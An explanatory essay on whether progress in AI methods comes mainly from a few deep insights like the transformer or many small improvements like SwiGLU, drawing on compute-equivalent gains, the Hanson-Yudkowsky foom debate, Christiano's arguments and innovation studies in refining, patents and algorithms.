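# Few deep insights or many incremental improvements: where progress in AI methods comes from

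## What do the two answers say, and how is a gain in AI methods counted?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems get better for two broad reasons. Developers use more computation to build them, and researchers find methods that need less computation to reach a given result. The second is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that it reduces the computation required several-fold each year, though the estimate has very wide error bars and includes gains from better training data. Researchers disagree about whether most of this reduction comes from a few large conceptual steps or from many small changes to existing methods.

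Two innovations with an author in common show the range of advances in AI methods. The first is the transformer. Until 2017 the standard systems for translating and modelling text were recurrent neural networks, which process a text one position at a time. The computer needs the network's internal state at the fourth word before it can compute the state at the fifth. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and extra processors do little to shorten it. Recurrent networks were already sometimes combined with attention, a mechanism that computes for each word how much weight every other word should have. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and kept the attention. The resulting design, the transformer, processes all positions of a training text at once, but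 it compares every pair of positions, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the text's length. On a standard English–German translation test, it beat the best earlier result by two points after three and a half days of training on eight processors. The design is now so widespread that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) includes the word "transformer" in its working definition of a large language model.

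Three years later Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight authors, made a much smaller change. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of two linear steps with an activation function between them. This function is a simple formula applied to each number separately. In the original transformer, it turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer tried replacements in which one set of numbers multiplies another. He narrowed the block by a third to keep the model's size and the amount of computation the same. With the variant SwiGLU, prediction error on unseen text fell from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer did not explain the improvement, and credited it to "divine benevolence". The developers of PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, three major families of language models, all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail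 Necessary?* (2026).

Deep insights and incremental improvements both count as algorithmic progress, but the two answers differ on how much of the total gain comes from each. Imagine ranking every innovation in AI methods since about 2012 by how much it contributed. On the first answer, the top two or three supply most of the total gain. On the second, the top few supply a modest share, and most of the gain comes from the many smaller innovations below them. Small improvements outnumber large ones either way, so the useful measure is the share of the gain that the largest few supply, not the number of innovations of each size. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in fewer and larger packages. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) try to answer the question experimentally for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress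 in AI*.

The answer affects whether a single developer could suddenly pull far ahead. Hanson argues that a team which finds a big lump "might jump way ahead" of its rivals, whereas many small improvements, found in many places, give no one team such an opening. The answer also affects whether past rates of progress are worth projecting. An average over hundreds of small innovations should be fairly stable because no single one changes it much, but an average over two or three events is a poor guide to when the next will come. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also urges caution because some past gains may have depended on the growth of computation itself, though its author considers this only weak evidence against projecting from the past.

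### Training, loss and compute

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. In training, text is run through the network, the prediction is compared with the token that actually followed, and all the parameters are adjusted slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated a very large number of times. The loss is the average error, and the error on each token is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss on a token is 1.39 if that probability was one quarter and 0.69 if it was one half, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

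Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run takes. A common approximation, which Gundlach and colleagues use, is six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text thus takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The smaller of the two 2017 transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues assume 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, about 4,000 times as much.

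Developers train a modern system in two phases. Pretraining is the long first run on a very large body of text. Post-training is everything that comes after, including further training on selected examples, teaching the model to use a web browser or a calculator, and letting it use more computation on each answer. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) found that the further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run in the techniques they surveyed. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. Measurements of algorithmic progress still mostly concern pretraining, partly because, as Epoch AI points out, developers publish little about how much compute they use afterwards.

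An innovation can change any of several parts of how a model is built and trained. The architecture determines which numbers the network combines with which; the transformer is an architecture. The optimizer is the rule for adjusting the parameters in response to measured errors. Vaswani and colleagues used an optimizer named Adam. They also had to choose how large the adjustments should be at each stage, so they increased the size steadily over the first 4,000 steps and then reduced it. The training recipe includes the architecture, the optimizer, the initial values of the parameters and other choices of this kind. A recipe has dozens of parts, and researchers have tried to improve nearly all of them.

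More compute lowers the loss in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that the loss of a transformer follows a power law in training compute, provided that the developer divides the compute well between the size of the model and the amount of data. Such a fitted formula is a scaling law. In the form that Gundlach and colleagues use it reads

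L = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and E the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. If one subtracts E and plots the remainder against compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the result is a straight line that slopes downward, and the scaling exponent α gives its steepness. For a modern transformer Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093. That is a shallow slope. Ten times the compute removes only about 19% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes roughly 1,700 times the compute.

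Differences in loss are a poor unit for comparing innovations because the slope is so shallow. With an exponent of 0.093, lowering the reducible loss by just 1% takes about 11% more compute, so an innovation that barely changes the loss can still save a meaningful amount of money.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose that the old method needs 300 units of compute to reach a certain loss and the new method needs 100. The compute-equivalent gain of the new method is then 300/100, or 3x. Davidson and colleagues coined the term because researchers report improvements on all sorts of tests, and ten percentage points on a mathematics test have no obvious exchange rate with ten on a test of general knowledge. Their procedure has four steps:

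1. Train a model with the old method and compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Train another with the new method and the same compute C, and measure its (better) performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ with which the old method would have reached that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A better method shifts the line on the scaling-law graph to the left. Epoch AI uses this picture to explain effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain. A developer with a 3x better method and 100 units of compute can do what formerly took 300. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways of reading the shift, as less compute for the same capability or as more capability for the same compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between the lines, and it is a single number only if the lines are parallel. If the new method's line is steeper,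 the gain grows with compute, which matters a great deal for the transformer.

The gain from changing the activation function is small. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers with SwiGLU and with GeLU, an older activation function, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The gain was 1.17x, so the SwiGLU model needed about 85% as much compute as the GeLU model.

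The original transformer paper allows a rough estimate of the gain, but the estimate depends heavily on which earlier system is used for comparison. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 on the English–German test, using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The best earlier system was an ensemble, a group of networks that produce a joint answer, and it scored 26.36 using 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The transformer did better with one twenty-third of the compute, so the gain over that system was more than 23x. But ensembles use a lot of extra compute for a small improvement in quality. A single network of the same earlier type scored 25.16 using 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and by the same reasoning the gain over it was at least about 2.9x. On the English–French test, the smaller transformer scored below both earlier systems, so this comparison shows no gain.

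This is why Davidson and colleagues specify that the old method must use its compute as well as it can. A wasteful baseline inflates the gain. For example, Hernandez and Brown estimated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. The estimate would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes through the data, even though the later methods would have been the same.

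A gain counted in this unit also applies to one measure of performance and may not appear on another. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences, shows a gain of more than 3,900x at following instructions but none on many other language tests. And because the unit counts operations, it ignores how quickly the hardware can carry them out. It therefore misses a good part of the transformer's appeal, which was that many processors could work on it at once. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that some innovations save time or energy without reducing the number of operations, and that others mainly make training more stable.

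### How shares of the total work

Gains multiply rather than add. If one change halves the compute requirement and another cuts it to a third, a run that used to take 600 units takes 300 with the first change and 100 with both, a gain of 6x. Hernandez and Brown split their 44x gain the same way, into fewer passes through the data and fewer operations per pass.

Because gains multiply, "most of the gain" has a less obvious meaning. If an innovation's share is measured by the compute it saves, that share depends on the order in which the innovations came. Suppose three innovations have gains of 10x, 3.16x and 3.16x, which together make 100x. A task that took 1,000 units of compute now takes 10, a saving of 990. If the 10x innovation came first, it cut 1,000 units to 100 and saved 900, or 91% of the total. If it came last, it cut 100 units to 10 and saved 90, or 9%.

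Logarithms remove the problem because they turn products into sums. The base-10 logarithm of a 100x gain is 2. The 10x innovation contributes 1 and the other two contribute 0.5 each, so the first accounts for half of the total and the others for a quarter each, regardless of their order. On this scale, about fifteen changes the size of SwiGLU equal one 10x innovation, and about thirty equal a 100x gain.

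Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352x gain to the move from an older recurrent network to the transformer, 3.7x to a later correction in how developers divide compute between model size and data, and 2.6x to all the smaller changes they included. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360x, and the transformer accounts for 72% of that on a logarithmic scale. The 352x is extrapolated from much smaller training runs to the compute budgets of 2023, so the 72% is accurate only if that extrapolation is.

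The arithmetic also assumes that the gains are independent, but measured gains often are not. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several small changes in one model, the joint gain was well below the product of the separate gains, so they scaled down the contribution of the small changes accordingly. Simply multiplying the published gains of individual innovations would therefore overstate how much the many small ones contribute.

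## Who holds which view, and how did the dispute develop?

The dispute began as an argument about whether a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world, which depends partly on whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, whether a generally intelligent AI might improve itself very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". They debated again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of about 700 pages, collects the posts and a transcript of the in-person debate.

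### The debate of 2008

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could be tools of this kind. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have pulled ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community".

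Hanson then listed factors that determine how far ahead the winner of a technological race finishes. One was how much a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky kept for the book, Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list but thought it left out an important factor, which was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He considered this a large part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

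Yudkowsky's main evidence that a few insights could matter so much was the human brain. It is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He held that intelligence depends on architecture, which in turn depends mostly on deep insights. In the 2011 debate he estimated that about ten insights were still missing, and thought that one or two important ones might be enough. He did not expect computation to be the obstacle, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a human's if anyone knew how to write it. His own organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, had sought funding to build a self-improving AI, which was a reasonable plan for a small group only if he was right.

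Hanson expected the sizes of insights to follow something like a power law, with many of small scope and a few of large scope, and he thought powerful insights about architecture were rare. He believed that a mind's capability comes mostly from content, meaning the facts, skills and habits that a society builds up over generations. He therefore saw promise in Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand as a huge set of logical statements. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained no knowledge of the real world.

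The debate often mixed up two disagreements. One is about whether improvements in method are large or small. The other is about whether method matters much compared with accumulated knowledge, which Hanson called "content". Hanson could be right that content matters most and still be wrong about the size of improvements in method. In a modern language model, the closest equivalent to content is what the model learns from its training text.

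### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and first learned from human experts' games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It passed human level after three days and became the strongest version yet.

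Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the program's success as evidence for his side. It had surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go without using any of it. Its design was simple and came from a single laboratory, whereas he read Hanson as implying that a capable system should need components from a market of suppliers. The speed of progress impressed him most. Within about two years, computer Go had gone from posing no real threat to professionals to playing far better than they did, and no AI had needed to improve itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against progress that fast. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate its own practice games, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI.

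Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another of computer science's many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, like sorting algorithms and linear regression. In his view, programmers still have to combine such tools in complicated ways to do most real jobs, and managing that complexity is usually harder than finding the right few tools. He therefore saw one more tool, however good, as little evidence about whether a handful will ever be enough to do the work of a whole economy.

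In 2018 Hanson also argued on statistical grounds that one big research gain should not much change anyone's estimate of how the sizes of AI gains are distributed, just as one big earthquake should not much change the estimate for earthquakes. He allowed that two in a row would be stronger evidence, and he proposed a test based on how unevenly citations are distributed across papers. The following year, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he granted that AlphaGo was a lump and did not fit the view that all teams progress equally and smoothly. But he thought it was in line with the lumps that computing had produced over the previous 70 years.

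The comparison with earthquakes is only partly fair. Seismologists have records of so many earthquakes that one more hardly changes their estimates. Nobody had a comparable catalogue of advances in AI, and the shape of their distribution was itself in dispute. With so little data, a single event can be substantial evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an advance like AlphaGo Zero was three times as likely if Yudkowsky was right as if Hanson was right, and that an observer initially gave Yudkowsky a 20% chance of being right. One such advance raises this to 43%, and a second, independent one raises it to 69%. Each advance triples the odds, so if two in a row would be strong evidence, the first provides half of it.

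Hanson's better point is that the true ratio may be much closer to one than to three. A power law predicts an occasional very large step, so his view allowed for something like AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky also chose AlphaGo Zero as his example after it had happened, from a long list of problems on which AI had made no such leap.

It is also unclear how much of the leap came from insight. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later debated Yudkowsky on the question, thought that anyone predicting progress in Go should have considered how much effort went into it. Single programmers wrote the earlier Go programs, whereas DeepMind put a large team on the problem. If the extra effort explains most of the gain, AlphaGo Zero is better evidence of what happens when a rich laboratory enters a neglected field than of how much progress a single insight can bring.

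### Secrets and crowded fields

By 2021 Christiano had become the main defender of gradual progress. He still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast transition to powerful AI, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He and Yudkowsky debated the question online that autumn.

Christiano argued from economics that if a goal is obviously valuable, many people will pursue it in every way they can think of. In fields with a lot of spending, most progress is therefore gradual by most measures, and a small group rarely finds a cheap idea with an enormous payoff that everyone else has missed. He saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception. He also expected investment in AI to keep growing until the supply of skilled people became the main limit, which would make such a discovery less likely each year.

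Yudkowsky answered with inventions that had depended on a "secret sauce". The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, and they did not do it by quadrupling the wingspan of one that had failed. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Christiano drew a different lesson from the Wright brothers. Few people were working on flying machines, because the first ones were worth very little. Aeroplanes had to become much better before they mattered, and in the process aviation became an industry with many people making improvements. On this view, two brothers could find an important secret because hardly anyone had a commercial reason to look for it, whereas AI developers now have a very strong one.

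Start-ups seem to be a harder case for Christiano. Small companies do sometimes beat large ones in crowded markets, and venture capital exists to invest in them. Christiano replied that start-ups rarely make rapid, unexpected progress towards a technological goal, and that the ones that do contribute a very small share of technological progress. This bears directly on whether a few large steps supply most of the gain, but he offered it as an impression, not a measurement.

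Christiano's critics had a good objection to the word "crowded". Unless he says in advance how wide a field is, almost no counterexample can refute his rule, because after any surprise a defender of gradual progress can say that the winner's particular problem was uncrowded. Plenty of people were working on flight when the Wrights began, if one counts balloons and airships, but few were working on machines heavier than air. Similarly, a new approach to AI could come from a part of the field where almost nobody was working, even while thousands of researchers worked on language models.

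Yudkowsky also returned to the example of chimpanzees, arguing that evolution had found a small change to an ape's brain that made mathematics, engineering and everything else possible at once, so similar changes must exist for AI. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could lie unused for a long time. AI developers do select for usefulness, and would pick up such improvements as soon as they could. The Astral Codex Ten summary sides with Christiano, at least in giving the analogy little weight. However, Christiano's answer assumes that developers can recognise an easy improvement within reach, which is less certain if the improvement requires an idea that nobody has had.

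A participant in a related discussion with Christiano argued that a qualitatively new idea often performs only slightly better than existing technology at first, because turning it into a working product takes many small steps, but that it then changes how fast the technology improves. A graph of performance would therefore look smooth almost everywhere, even if much of the eventual progress depended on a few such ideas. Christiano, who holds that progress is smooth, largely accepted this description, though he thought that new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones and that people in large fields notice them well before they catch up.

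### Who was right in 2008?

About fifteen years after the debate, a reviewer searched the book for predictions that events had since tested and concluded that Hanson had done slightly better. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which modern AI has bypassed entirely. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge on a standard and that improvements to one system would carry over easily to others. The reviewer also thought Hanson was closer to the truth about hardware. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter far more than computation, but nearly all the advances of the following decade used rapidly growing amounts of computation.

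The reviewer again leaned towards Hanson on whether progress comes from few insights or many, citing OpenAI head Sam Altman, who had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a great many small changes rather than a few big ones. Readers who disagreed pointed to the transformer, whose central idea is very simple. One of them thought GPT-4 was mainly GPT-3 with far more compute and the engineering needed to use it. He was willing to bet that within two or three years a short, simple program would match GPT-4, and that at most two concrete insights would separate that program from GPT-3.

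Neither observation measures how much each source contributed to the gain. Altman compared two models that were both transformers, so his remark leaves out whatever the transformer contributed. He also described how many changes there were without giving their size. A hundred improvements with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.02x each multiply to about 7x, while the gain from a single 100x insight would be more than twice as large on a logarithmic scale.

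The transformer's simplicity is no better as a measure, because a short program may result from a long search. The first system to reach a new level often contains clumsy parts that later developers find they can remove, so the final version shows little of that work. Conversely, rockets are complicated machines, even though a few principles explain how to steer them.

Both sides can cite the same system as evidence. A single simple architecture now handles text, images and speech, which supports Yudkowsky's view that general ability does not need a separate mechanism for every task. But nearly every developer uses that architecture and benefits from the others' improvements to it, as Hanson predicted. Language models also learn from a huge amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content much better than AlphaGo Zero did.

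Yudkowsky has since written that events went further in his direction than he had argued in 2008. He was surprised by how little architectural complexity a general system needs and by how quickly such systems improve with more compute. Hanson wrote after the 2011 debate that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that new architecture deserves only a little credit. Their accounts of what happened are now fairly close, since both involve a great deal of computation and a design with few parts, but they still differ over how much credit the design deserves.

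One reader of the review tried to separate the two by asking whether a stock of modern AI chips or a copy of *Attention Is All You Need* would have helped researchers more in 2008. He thought the paper would have helped them make a lot of progress even on the computers they had. That is doubtful if the transformer's advantage grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues assume in their estimate, because the paper would then have been much less useful in 2008 than it is to a developer today.

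## How are the sizes of innovations distributed in other technologies and other algorithms?

Much of Hanson's confidence came from outside AI. When he returned to the dispute in 2018, he appealed to a "vast literature" on innovation, which in his view clearly shows that most of the value usually lies in many small innovations. He named nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions. If he is right about what usually happens, anyone who expects AI to advance in a few large steps has to explain why AI should be different. The literature supports him in part, but some of it seems at first to show nearly the opposite.

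### Rayon and petrol

Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, used thirty years of detailed cost records from several DuPont rayon plants to estimate how much various kinds of technical change had contributed to the fall in costs. Technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the rise in productivity. According to a later account of the book, minor changes together produced about 80% of the reduction in unit cost.

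This strongly supports Hanson, but only within one technology. Hollander's plants already made rayon, so the 80% excludes the invention of rayon, much as Altman's comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-4 excluded the invention of the transformer.

Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, followed an industry through several changes of technology. Refiners get more petrol out of crude oil by cracking it, or splitting its large molecules into smaller ones. They introduced nine successful cracking processes between 1913 and 1950. Enos divided progress into a first phase, from the invention of a process to its first commercial plant, and a second phase, covering all later improvement. For four processes he compared the resources needed at the end of each phase. The table gives his figures for labour, in hours per 100,000 ton-miles of transport that the petrol could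 power.

| Process | First commercial plant | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | 56.0 (1913) | 9.1 (1922) |
| Tube and Tank | 12.3 (1922) | 4.4 (1938) |
| Houdry | 4.7 (1938) | no figure |
| Fluid | 0.8 (1942) | 0.4 (1955) |

Labour fell 140-fold over the whole period. The improvements within the Burton, Tube and Tank and Fluid processes multiply to about a 34-fold reduction, or a little over 70% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The share could be higher, because Enos had no figure for improvements to the Houdry process. He concluded that improving a process mattered as much economically as introducing it, and seemed to save more resources per unit of output than replacing it with a better one.

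However, Enos's "improvement" includes building larger plants, adopting advances from other industries and learning to run the equipment well, in addition to small inventions. In AI, the equivalent of a larger plant is more compute, which does not count as algorithmic progress.

In these figures, new processes also get little credit for the improvements they made possible. The first Houdry plant needed slightly more labour than the mature process it replaced, though only a third as much fuel. Houdry's was also the first practical process to use a catalyst, a substance that promotes the reaction. Other oil companies developed the Fluid process to get around his patents. Much of the later progress therefore depended on a step that hardly shows up in the labour figures. The history of refining fits the view, which Christiano largely accepted, that a new approach often starts out no better than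 the old one but has more room to improve.

### How a few innovations can hold most of the value

Economists find that the returns from innovations are very unequally distributed. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, report that the top 10% of innovations in their samples earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. A companion paper by Scherer and co-authors describes eight samples of this kind, including the profits on 98 drugs launched in the United States in the 1970s and 66 from the early 1980s. The values of patents are similarly unequal. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* gives estimates by Pakes in which the most valuable tenth of patents held 47% of the total value in Germany, 56% in the United Kingdom and 69% in France, while the least valuable half held 7%, 3% and 2%.

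This is weaker evidence against Hanson than it first appears, because a tenth of a large number of innovations is still a lot, and the dispute over AI is about the largest two or three.

Suppose that a field produces 1,000 innovations. Of these, 900 are worth 1 unit each, 90 are worth 10, nine are worth 100 and one is worth 1,000, for a total of 3,700. The 900 smallest together hold only 24% of the value, while the top tenth hold 76% and the single largest holds 27%. In a second field, 900 innovations are worth 1 unit each and the other 100 are worth 28 each. The total is again 3,700 and the top tenth again hold 76%, but no single innovation holds even 1%. Finding the largest innovation would therefore give a large advantage in the first field but almost none in the second.

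How much of the total value comes from large innovations depends on how quickly innovations become rarer as they get larger. In the first field, innovations ten times as valuable are about ten times as rare, so each size contributes about the same total value. If they were twenty times as rare, with the same four sizes and one innovation of the largest size, the smallest innovations would account for 53% of the value. If they were only five times as rare, the single largest innovation would account for 53%.

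Scherer and Harhoff found returns so unequal that even an investor with many projects could not average out the luck. This would be surprising if the winners were all about the same size, as in the second field, so that field seems less realistic. The finding suggests that a handful of very large successes make a real difference to the total.

Even so, their results do not contradict Hollander's, because the two kinds of study count different things. A sample of patents or drugs leaves out most of the adjustments that plant engineers make every month. An inventor's profit is also a poor measure of technical improvement, since a slightly better drug may take most of a market. A direct comparison with AI would require measuring the performance gain from every innovation, large and small, and neither kind of study does this.

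### Algorithms outside machine learning

Other software is a closer comparison. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records of progress in logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, industrial optimisation and machine learning. Grace wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation under a new name, but her findings were closer to Hanson's view. Improvements tended to be incremental and formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

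Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. Perhaps half of that came from faster computers. But Grace thought that virtually all the progress since 2006 had come in one jump. On one rating list, two large rises coincided with new versions of a program called Rybka, while twelve other changes of program were much less visible.

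Her most detailed data concern Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Researchers hold regular competitions for programs that solve such problems. Grace compared 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The best solution time fell by 35% on average over two years, but the change varied widely between problems. Some became almost trivial, some hardly changed and a few took longer than before.

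An older set of results, compiled by the researcher João Marques-Silva, shows sharper leaps. One problem was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 1994 but took a hundredth of a second to solve in 1996. He chose his examples to illustrate fast progress, so they don't show how common such leaps are, and it is unclear what hardware he used. But they do show that average performance over many problems can improve gradually even when the time needed to solve individual problems drops suddenly.

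Grace's curves also measure performance, not the innovations behind it, so they could be smooth even if progress came from a few large ideas that programmers took years to exploit. Smooth progress can also end abruptly. Grace reported that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades, but AlphaGo broke that pattern within a few years of her report. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her figures without updating them, and notes that machine learning had generally seen more progress since.

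Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found a very different pattern. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its number of steps in the worst case grew more slowly with the size of the problem. For a list of n items, cutting the steps from about n² to about n makes an algorithm a million times faster when n is a million. By this measure, the average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. Algorithms had "large, but infrequent improvements", whereas hardware improved smoothly.

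This contrast with Grace comes largely from how Sherry and Thompson count improvements. A programmer who makes a program run twice as fast, without changing how the number of operations grows with the size of the input, has made no improvement by their measure. They did check whether the large improvements came with extra operations that this measure leaves out, by reconstructing fuller operation counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. In general they did not, so the large improvements are real. But Sherry and Thompson worked from published descriptions of algorithms, which omit most of the tuning that makes a working program faster. Grace's competition times include that tuning, so her data can show small improvements that theirs cannot.

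Sherry and Thompson's other main result is that the gain from a new algorithm depends on the size of the problem. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the item in a collection most similar to a given one, the total improvement was 15x for a collection of 100 items and about 4 million x for 100 million items. The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems of size 1,000 and by 28% a year for problems of size one billion. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar claim about the transformer, whose gain they say depends on training compute.

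Sherry and Thompson's results apply to AI only by analogy, because they studied only problems with a provably correct answer. They excluded even chess ratings, and a language model's predictions fit their definition no better. But their results weaken any argument from a few familiar examples. Half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement and 14% were transformed, so we can infer very little about how something will improve from the fact that it is an algorithm. The industrial studies give a firmer reason to expect that small changes contribute a substantial share of progress in AI too, but much less guidance on how large the biggest steps will be.

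### Hanson's citation test

In 2018, Hanson proposed using citations to test whether progress in AI is unusually lumpy, without measuring every innovation. Larger advances attract more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have a more unequal distribution of citations. He quoted a paper in *Science* which found that most disciplines follow the same curve once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year. Hanson expected citations in recent machine learning to be not much more unequal than in other fields, though he gave no citation counts for it.

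Hanson saw that the test could fail if researchers cite advances according to their rank within a field instead of their size. Suppose the best advance in one field is fifty times as large as the tenth best, and in another field only twice as large. If the best paper in each field gets ten times the citations of the tenth best, the two fields will have the same citation curve even though progress is much lumpier in the first. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted to see clear evidence that fields differ greatly in lumpiness.

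The *Science* paper gives some reason to take the problem more seriously than he did. In its model, researchers are more likely to cite a paper that already has many citations, which could produce similar curves in fields where the advances are of very different sizes. The model also allows for each paper's own appeal, so citations still carry some information. But a match between machine learning and other fields would be weak evidence that their progress is equally lumpy, while a clear mismatch would be more informative.

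Commenters on Overcoming Bias raised two further objections. The first was that companies may keep their most important advances secret, so that citations miss them. The reply was that people who call recent progress lumpy point to published results, and the test can at least be applied to those. The second was that progress in AI may become lumpy only when systems start to improve themselves, in which case we could learn nothing about it from past citations. But anyone who treats AlphaGo Zero as evidence of a new lumpiness is claiming that AI has already crossed some such threshold.

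Hanson also suggested comparing how unequally patent value is distributed in different subjects. This avoids the problem of rank, because monetary values can show how much more valuable one invention is than another. Scherer and Harhoff's results range from 48% to 93%, which hints that lumpiness may vary more between fields than the citation curves suggest. However, their samples also differ in the kind of innovation, which could explain some of the range.

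## What separates a deep insight from a small improvement?

People who count patents or citations can let inventors and authors decide what counts as one advance. Nobody has drawn up a list of advances in AI methods, and people who call the transformer a deep insight and SwiGLU a small improvement rarely say what rule they are using.

The simplest rule is size. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who says that leading companies frequently find compute-equivalent gains of about 1.2x, sometimes find 2x and very occasionally 10x. But a corrected setting can save as much compute as a new idea, and the saving may be small when someone first finds an idea and large ten years later. People who call an idea deep may have any of five questions in mind:

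- How different was it from what researchers had already tried?
- How large was the gain when they first found it?
- Does the gain grow with compute?
- How many later improvements depend on it?
- How soon would others have found it?

The answers matter for different parts of the dispute. A developer can get far ahead with an idea only if its rivals would take a long time to find it, however original it is. A forecast depends more on whether the gain from an idea keeps growing as budgets rise.

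### Where six ideas came from

Attention appeared about three years before the transformer. Earlier translation networks encoded a whole sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers and produced the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck, so they added attention, which let the network search the original sentence for relevant parts as it produced each word. Their system roughly matched the best existing one for English–French, which used older statistical methods, so attention did not at first raise the best translation quality by much.

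*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016) then dropped the recurrent network altogether. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The model beat earlier ones with almost a tenth of the parameters, and its parts could run in parallel. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the paper's four authors, also proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, which is attention among the words of a single text, according to a footnote in the transformer paper.

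Other researchers were also trying to get rid of step-by-step processing. ByteNet and ConvS2S, two translation systems, handled all positions at once by repeatedly combining neighbouring words, but they needed more operations to connect words further apart. The transformer connects any two words in a constant number of steps. Vaswani and colleagues also adopted residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. They added multi-head attention, which runs several attention operations side by side. As far as they knew, the transformer was the first system to turn one sequence into another using self-attention alone.

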